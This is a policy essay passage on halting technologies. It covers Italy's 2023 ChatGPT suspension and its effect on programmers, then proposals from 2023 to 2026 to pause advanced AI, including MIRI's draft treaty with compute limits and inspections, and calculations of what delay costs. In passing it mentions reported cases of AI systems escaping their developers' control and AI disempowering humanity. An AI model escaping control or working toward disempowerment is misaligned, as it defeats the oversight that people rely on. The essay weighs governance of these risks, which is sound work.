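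The order told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy for the time being, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The two sides held a video meeting on 5 April. On 11 April the authority set out nine measures in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to carry out the first seven by 30 April, and the suspension would end once it had:

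1. publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training
2. let people object to its use of data about them from other sources
3. let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased
4. show the notice to users before they signed up or returned
5. rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training on users' data, and stop relying on its contract with them
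6. let users object to training on their own conversations
7. ask users their age and turn away those who were too young

The other two requirements had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and propose a real age verification system by 31 May.

OpenAI told the authority on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. Details in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) suggest that the authority accepted less than full compliance. OpenAI said only that it was still researching how to correct false statements and that people could send it a request. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent agreed, but a ten-year-old could get past this by entering an earlier birth year. An official could check most of these measures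 by opening the website, which helps explain why the halt was so short. But the measures were proxies for privacy and child protection, and the hardest problem, a model that makes false statements about real people, remained after the service returned.

### A fine that didn't last

The investigation continued for another year and a half. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign, announcing both in December. Its main findings were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had told users too little, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The authority also objected that OpenAI had run its original information campaign, an interview and newspaper advertisements, without first agreeing the content with officials.

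A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, one national authority leads on a company's cross-border activities, normally the one in the country of its main European establishment. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But in February 2024, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court required pending cases to move to Ireland from that point, and that other countries' regulators had already transferred theirs.

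The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, but ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) considers the result, in practice, a defeat for the authority on the merits. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled fine the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. Unlike the emergency order, which led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, the slower and more careful decision had no effect.

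### What the suspension did to programmers' work

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT gave economists a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare the change in Italian users' activity after the order with the change among users in Austria and France, a method called difference-in-differences. It reports that Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

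That figure reflects a small estimated drop in absolute terms, and it covers only releases, meaning finished versions of software, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4 percent of those users published a release, and the estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points. The sample had about 960 such users in Italy, so about 12 fewer people published a release each day for two days. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 9 percent to one of 91 percent. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

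A year later, the same researchers replaced the study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared four working days before the order with four after it and found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the order, and project owners accepted more of their code. One explanation is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's errors.

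Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* and found a different result. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week suspension until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Productivity fell most among novices, the group that did better in the other study.

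Both results could be true if beginners benefited from a few days without a distracting tool but were worse off without it for the rest of the month. The longer study is the better guide to the effects of a month's halt, since most software takes more than four days to write. But only one country lost access, so anything else unusual in Italy that April could have affected the estimate. A drop of a few percent in programmers' output seems plausible, but not a collapse.

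Many people also looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Italy appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the suspension, Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points higher, on a scale of 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected from trends elsewhere in the EU. It averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. Searches don't show how many people got through, but every successful workaround makes the measured disruption from the suspension look smaller.

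### Comparing the three halts

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable embryo editing | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | A small number of specialist laboratories | Anyone with the skills and access to a fertility clinic | One company |
| How visible a breach was | Fairly high in open science, low in secret military work | Low until somebody announced a birth | High for the company, low for individual users |
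| Commercial stakes | Small but growing | Small in 2018, now growing | Large worldwide, modest in one country |
| Condition for ending | A conference, then containment rules | Safety and "broad societal consensus" | Seven listed measures |
| Length | About seven months | Since 2015, with no end date | About four weeks |

The number of actors matters less than their incentive to break a halt. Suppose 300 clinics could implant an edited embryo, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of trying it in a given year. The chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. With only five clinics, it would be 0.5 percent. But if five companies each had a 20 percent chance of cheating, because billions of dollars depended on it, the chance that at least one cheated would be 67 percent.

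Frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA in that a few expert groups do most of the advanced work and some of their members have raised the alarm. Graded containment also carries over fairly well, and Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories. But the biologists of 1974 had hardly any products to sell, and many depended on the same public funder. They could also test their fears by infecting mice. Tests for dangerous aims in an AI model can't yet give comparable reassurance, as METR's review of Anthropic showed. A pause that waited for such reassurance might last much longer than seven months, and the evidence might make the risk look worse.

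The embryo case shows that a halt can be broken in secret. An AI company could also break a promise internally, and employees who noticed would need somewhere safe to report it. AI should be easier to police in other ways, because training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips, while an embryo laboratory fits in a few rooms. But the incentive to cheat is stronger. An AI developer that secretly broke a pause could gain a lead in a huge market, while editing one embryo brings little profit and gives rivals no reason to hurry.

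Italy's order shows that a regulator can stop a popular AI service almost overnight under a law written before the service existed. The order worked because OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Europe. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek (Garante Privacy, 2026), after they had said that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The order against OpenAI stopped only the use of ChatGPT in Italy, so the company could keep training models in the United States and serving users elsewhere. Proposals since 2023 to halt advanced AI mainly target development, and blocking a website doesn't affect a model that a company uses only internally.

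Some technologies have slowed for decades without a formal moratorium. Between 1978 and 2013, the United States didn't start building any nuclear reactor that later went into service. Safety regulation contributed by raising costs, but high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed. People who favour slowing AI can fairly take this as evidence that ordinary regulation can hold back a whole industry without a world government or a police state. But France, and later China, kept building reactors during this period. AI models are also easier to move between countries than reactors, since anyone with a copy of a trained model's files can run it elsewhere.

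## Proposals to halt advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Since March 2023, campaigners, researchers and a US senator have proposed stopping companies from building more capable AI systems, which Italy's order did not do. None of the proposals has taken effect. They differ in what they would stop and what would allow work to resume, so a decisive objection to one may barely apply to another.

### What each proposal would stop

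The best-known proposal is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published it in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Early signers included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

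The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no firm condition for ending it. Laboratories were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, but the signers didn't say what would happen if the protocols weren't ready. They also didn't say how to measure "more powerful". No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. The letter is now mostly of historical interest, since its threshold would today halt the training of many models small enough to run on a laptop.

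In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. Its signers wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported doing so, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Almost 65,000 people soon signed, according to the institute's newsletter, including eight Nobel laureates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden.

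The proposal is a pause because it has conditions for ending, although its signers called it a prohibition. It shares a weakness with the 2015 statement on embryo editing, since nobody has the job of deciding when a consensus exists. It also doesn't specify how close to superintelligence a developer may come, and nobody can reliably tell beforehand which training run would cross the line.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, tried to solve that problem with a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs well before superintelligence and restrict research that leads to it, possibly for decades.

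Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed two halts. Earlier in 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres. According to Gizmodo, it covered facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, and those that draw more than 20 megawatts and use high-performance racks or liquid cooling. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required government approval of AI systems before release and kept data centres from raising electricity prices. Companies would still be able to train models in their existing data centres.

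The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets development directly. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

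The proposal combines a permanent ban, which amounts to abandonment, with a pause. The condition for ending the pause is clearer than those in the letter and the statement, but meeting it depends heavily on politics. Few government departments are ever fully staffed, and a president who wanted the pause to last could leave posts vacant.

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that existing models meet that test. The bill introduced three weeks later narrowed the definition. According to Stan, it requires a system to beat humans in most domains or tasks, though a court would still have to decide what counts as a domain. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment.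 A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would let it resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Nothing definite |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
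| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A proven record in alignment, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, and work on systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | Permanently for the first, temporarily for the second | For the second, a staffed department with clear rules |

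The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

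### How the draft treaty would work

MIRI's draft is the only one of these proposals that details how to enforce a halt internationally. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A technical body under the council would run the daily work. The council could make changes only by consensus, and either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions.

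The treaty would first limit computing by banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ limit. Their owners could keep running them but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

A company that wanted to train a customer service model with 10²³ operations would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing needed. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the data centre, check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and give written permission. If the half-trained model showed worrying abilities, the technical body could order the company to pause.

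Next, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Each country would give the technical body a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Countries would need approval to move chips, and would have to treat broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

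The number 16 follows from the computing limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they would reach 10²² operations in about a week and the banned level of 10²⁴ in two years.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is fairly practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to work there too.

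Inside declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure the power supply and rerun some of the owner's declared work to see whether it matched. Chips whose use they couldn't verify would be switched off. If a country suspected a secret site elsewhere, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 of these a year.

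But a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. This is a serious gap in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. The draft partly makes up for it by forbidding them to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might help intelligence agencies find a secret site.

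Better training methods would weaken this threshold, as they do California's, so limiting chips isn't enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

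Each country in the treaty would have to punish people within its borders who did banned research. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join. Members could respond to violations with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. That wording could cover sabotage or military force, so a dispute over a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

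### What inspectors could and could not verify

Scher and colleagues think the largest data centres would be hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Their assumption about the speed of a chip also shows what a hidden site of each size could do:

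| Hidden H100s | Chance of detection | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 32 years |

Inspectors would probably catch a country that secretly tried to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but they could easily miss one that broke the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. A higher limit would be easier to verify, though it would permit more dangerous models.

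In a declared facility, inspectors could tell fairly well whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so slow cables would largely prevent it. Finding out what a running model was working on would be much harder, because from the outside a model answering tax questions looks much like one designing a better way to train its successor.

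In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this hardly mattered, because the models of the time didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is out of date, since AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A treaty signed today would have to provide for monitoring the use of models as well as their training, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive and might eventually be impossible.

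Remote monitoring cannot yet replace inspectors. Chips with secure built-in controls could report their own use, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop. The research ban is the hardest part to verify. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if a hundred disappeared from public work. But a handful of people pursuing an unusual method on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

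### Irreversible harm, lost benefits and slow laws

The main argument for a halt is that some mistakes can't be corrected. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and that no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk. Regulators usually learn from accidents, which they couldn't do if the first serious accident killed everyone.

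Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, stressed the harm of waiting in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). If advanced AI would speed up medicine and make people much richer, each year of delay also leads to deaths and leaves people worse off, although those affected are harder to identify. Supporters of a halt reply that it would spare existing models and narrow medical tools, and Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI. These exemptions would reduce the loss but not remove it, because the general-purpose models that a halt would stop are increasingly useful in science. Whether waiting would do more harm than proceeding depends mostly on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

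Supporters also argue that ordinary law is too slow, and there is good evidence for this. The European Union has postponed legal duties, and the Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in California's law. When Sanders announced the bill, he pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). He and Casar argue that companies shouldn't be allowed to build stronger systems until rules are in place.

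But a halt is also a law, and legislators who take years to agree on reporting duties are unlikely to agree quickly on prison terms. Once a halt passed, though, officials could apply it immediately, because "Do not train above 10²⁵ operations" is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different case for staying with regulation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. However, they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore recommend reforming institutions, and they call society's resilience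 the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is safer whichever model the attacker used, and preparing it doesn't require China's agreement.

Scher and colleagues reply that resilience is worthwhile but won't be enough, because for some technologies, such as biological weapons, attack may take far fewer resources than defence. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a time. Governments should invest in resilience with or without a halt. Whether it can replace a halt depends on how much time there is to adapt, and AI that does much of its own development would shorten that time.

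### Rivals and stockpiled chips

Trump's objection to slowing down is that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A country that stops alone gives up some of its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They conclude that a halt has to be global. Several company leaders have set a similar condition for their support. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other countries and companies joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition.

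In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether countries should race to build advanced AI. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is safer than the loser. But if an uncontrolled AI system would kill the winner too, a country may do better by holding back, even while its rival continues.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 30 to 60 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent. If winning is worth 100 points and a catastrophe is worth minus 1,000, racing adds an expected 30 points and subtracts 50, so not racing is better. If a catastrophe is worth only minus 500, racing adds 30 and subtracts 25, so racing is better. Governments can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about the danger, and persuading a rival that the danger is real may do as much to prevent a race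 as a treaty would. Grace's argument does little to persuade a government that thinks the danger is small, as the Trump administration appears to.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, took a middle position in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He would have chosen a worldwide, well-enforced pause but was unsure whether a partial one would be better than none. He preferred that companies promise to stop if tests showed that their models had become dangerous. Anthropic made such a promise and later withdrew it, which has weakened that alternative.

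Another objection is that chips and ideas would pile up during a halt, a problem known as overhang. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, a developer would have about 40 percent more after a six-month pause and eight times as much after three years. It could then train a far stronger model in a single step, without the intermediate models in which researchers would have found problems gradually. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at EleutherAI, made this a central argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023).

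Belrose's argument works well against the 2023 letter, which covered only training. MIRI's draft addresses much of it by restricting research and letting the council limit chip production. Governments could also raise the computing limit in steps after a halt, although a country that feared falling behind would be tempted to skip some steps. A long halt would probably reduce investment in chips, because companies buy many of them to train the models it would forbid.

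### "Pause to do what?"

Belrose also argued that safety researchers need capable models to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling general intelligence to experiment on, and they worked mostly on theory and toy problems. Belrose considered that period a natural experiment in what safety research looks like during a pause, and judged the results poor.

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, what developers would do next if they all agreed to pause. Schulman admitted he had no good answer. A pause achieves little if nobody knows what would make it safe to resume. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 at least had a specific question they could test.

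Researchers could do more during a pause now than in 2023, because a halt on new training would leave them models far more capable than GPT-4 to study. They could usefully spend a year designing better tests for dangerous aims, since METR found that the existing tests were a weakness in Anthropic's report. This answers Belrose's objection only for the next few years of research, because a model much more capable than today's might fail in ways that today's models can't.

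Some AI companies hope instead that AI will do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because a system strong enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous, and people would have trouble checking its answers. Their draft treaty could also hinder safety work, because it restricts better methods for training general-purpose models, and some of those methods improve both safety and ability. For example, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow their users' intentions, and it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but the technical body would have to decide case by case whether a new training method counted as safety research.

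### Permanence, surveillance and the largest companies

Barnett feared that a temporary halt would become permanent. People blame officials who allow a dangerous system if it does harm, but few blame them for a cure that arrives ten years late. The earlier halts are mixed evidence for this fear. The biologists resumed most of their work within a year, but the restraint on embryo editing has no end date.

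MIRI's draft makes a permanent halt more likely, because its limits stay in place until the United States and China agree to relax them. Whichever country was behind might refuse, to keep the other from pulling ahead. A treaty that expired after five years unless both countries renewed it would have the opposite problem, since either could end the halt by refusing. Scher and colleagues defend a long halt on the grounds that nobody knows how hard alignment is and that a treaty designed to last can always end early. An early end is possible in principle, but it would be difficult to achieve if two rivals had to agree that the danger had passed.

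Barnett also worries that a lasting halt could require oppressive surveillance. The draft would let foreign officials interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already inspect nuclear plants continuously and restrict nuclear research. They also think that racing ahead threatens freedom more, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

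The amount of surveillance needed depends on how well the research ban works. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after three years a task that now takes 16 H100 chips would take less than one. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their proposal restricts research partly to avoid this, but enforcing the restrictions means monitoring what scientists study and publish. The surveillance would be tolerable for a few years if it covered only large data centres and a few thousand specialists. Over several decades, it would probably have to expand.

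The computer scientist Andrew Ng and others have suspected since 2023 that large companies exaggerate the danger of AI to obtain rules that keep out smaller competitors. This is a better argument against expensive licensing than against a halt on frontier training, which would hurt the largest companies first because few others can afford such training. Sanders and Casar's bill includes both. Its pause would stop the market leaders, but the charters that follow could favour them, because they can best afford the lawyers and safety staff needed to obtain one. A halt could also protect the leaders if they kept selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to train a better one.

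### Whether the public wants to slow, regulate or ban AI

Polls are easy to misuse in this debate because the answers depend on which proposals the pollster offers. In January 2025, a YouGov survey commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI asked the same 2,344 British adults about two proposals. 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI, so at least 27 percent supported the safety law without supporting the ban.

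The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a pause with people who want development to end, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and few people would choose an option that allows development before a system is shown to be safe.

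Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI, surveyed Americans in the spring of 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. This is better evidence than the other two surveys that people accept some delay, because the question included a drawback of the rules and one of the sponsors had no reason to exaggerate support for slowing down. But the question was about slower progress as a side effect of rules, which is much milder than a halt.

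In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. People with that view could favour stricter testing, a six-month pause or a permanent ban. Together, the surveys show broad support for binding rules that slow AI down and weaker support for prohibition. None of the pollsters asked whether people would accept foreign inspectors in their country's data centres, or a halt that might last for decades.

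## Calculating whether delay is worth its cost

Barnett objects that people would die during a pause whom AI could have saved. Weighing this objection requires calculating how much safer a year's delay would have to make AI to justify the deaths that AI could have prevented in that year. In 2003 and again in 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about what would be lost by delay, and he reached very different answers.

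### Ten million years, or as soon as possible

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live happily across the reachable universe if technology advanced far enough. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of those lives. Yet he concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, because a delay shortens the future slightly while extinction removes all of it. He thought cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

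If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about one in a billion.

This calculation depends on some strong assumptions. A life that starts in a million years must count as much as one already under way, and twice as many happy people must be twice as good. There must be no overall loss if everyone now alive dies and equally happy people take their place. The civilisation that emerges after the delay must also be as good as the one that would have emerged without it.

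Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play that game is safe.

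His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If AI went well, it would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it now lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so he would accept any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

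The two papers start from different premises, so they don't contradict each other. Bostrom already noted in 2003 that utilitarians who count only existing people would need a modified version of his conclusion.

### A break-even calculation

As a simplified example, suppose there are eight billion people and 0.75 percent of them, or 60 million, die each year, which is close to the real rate. Assume also that AI saves everyone alive when it arrives if it goes well, and kills them all if it goes badly. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, launching now saves 7.2 billion people on average. After a year's wait, only 7.94 billion people are left to save, so the risk must have fallen to about 9.3 percent for the later launch to save as many.

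More generally, let *p* be the risk of catastrophe and *d* the share of people who die each year. Launching now saves a share 1 − *p*. Waiting a year saves (1 − *d*) × (1 − the new risk), which is larger only if the year cuts the risk by more than

*d* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *d*).

With *p* at 10 percent and *d* at 0.75 percent, a year's delay must cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a year of safety research would cut it by only half a point, launching now is better.

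Smaller medical benefits can reverse that conclusion. The example treats anyone who dies before AI arrives as lost, which makes sense only if AI would give people vastly longer lives. Suppose instead that AI would prevent half of each year's deaths, and measure the outcome in years of life. Success then adds fewer years than the example assumed, and a catastrophe takes away many years that people would have had without AI. If death rates are otherwise constant, the required cut in risk is roughly *d* × (*s* − *p*), where *s* is the share of deaths that AI prevents. That is 0.3 points here, so a cut of half a point is enough to justify waiting. If AI would prevent less than 10 percent of deaths, it would be better never to launch it than to take a 10 percent risk of killing everyone.

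Counting later generations reverses the verdict much more decisively. With a billion-year future at stake, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point, and the 60 million people who die during the delay hardly affect the result.

But safety research probably has diminishing returns. Suppose the first year lowers the risk by two points, the second by one, the third by half a point, and so on. The best wait is then fairly short under every premise:

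| What counts | Cut needed to justify a year's wait at 10% risk | Best total wait with shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, if AI saves them all | 0.7 points | 2 years |
| People now alive, if AI prevents half of deaths | 0.3 points | 3 years |
| A billion-year future, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes that AI would remove | 0.09 points | 5 years |
| A billion-year future, with no other dangers | 0.0000001 points | 25 years |

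The value of future people justifies a delay of ten million years only if the delay keeps making AI safer. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, also limit how long it makes sense to wait. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

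### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's timing model works on the same principle but lets people choose any launch date. Research lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year. His formula for the best date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, *m*₁ is the rate after it and *r* is the speed at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent, to match a life expectancy of 40 years, and *m*₁ at about 0.07 percent. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 5 percent, people should launch immediately. Starting from 20 percent they should wait eight months, and from 50 percent about nine years. Very slow progress favours an earlier launch because waiting gains little, and very fast progress does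 so because the risk soon becomes small.

These short waits depend heavily on the death rate. At 2.5 percent a year, 22 percent of the people now alive would die within a decade, but at the present rate of about 0.75 percent, fewer than 8 percent would. Putting 0.75 percent into the same formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19 to 6 percent and lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, because today's population will age, but still much longer than eight months.

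The results also depend on how people value future years. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and research can't reduce it. In the basic model, people should launch at once. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, they should never launch. If life after AI would also be twice as good as life today, they should again launch at once.

A more elaborate version of the calculation supports a late pause, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself before deploying it widely. In one scenario such a system is five years away, and the risk falls quickly in the first few months after it exists, then more slowly. The best pause once the system exists is about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, and about sixteen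 months if it is 50 percent.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simple example, a 20-year-old with a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year should want to wait a year if doing so cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying should want to wait only if it cuts the risk by more than 4.7 points. Bostrom infers that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy prioritizing the worst off would bring the date forward. The best date is significantly later on the view that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, but Bostrom rejects that view because AI might restore old people to health.

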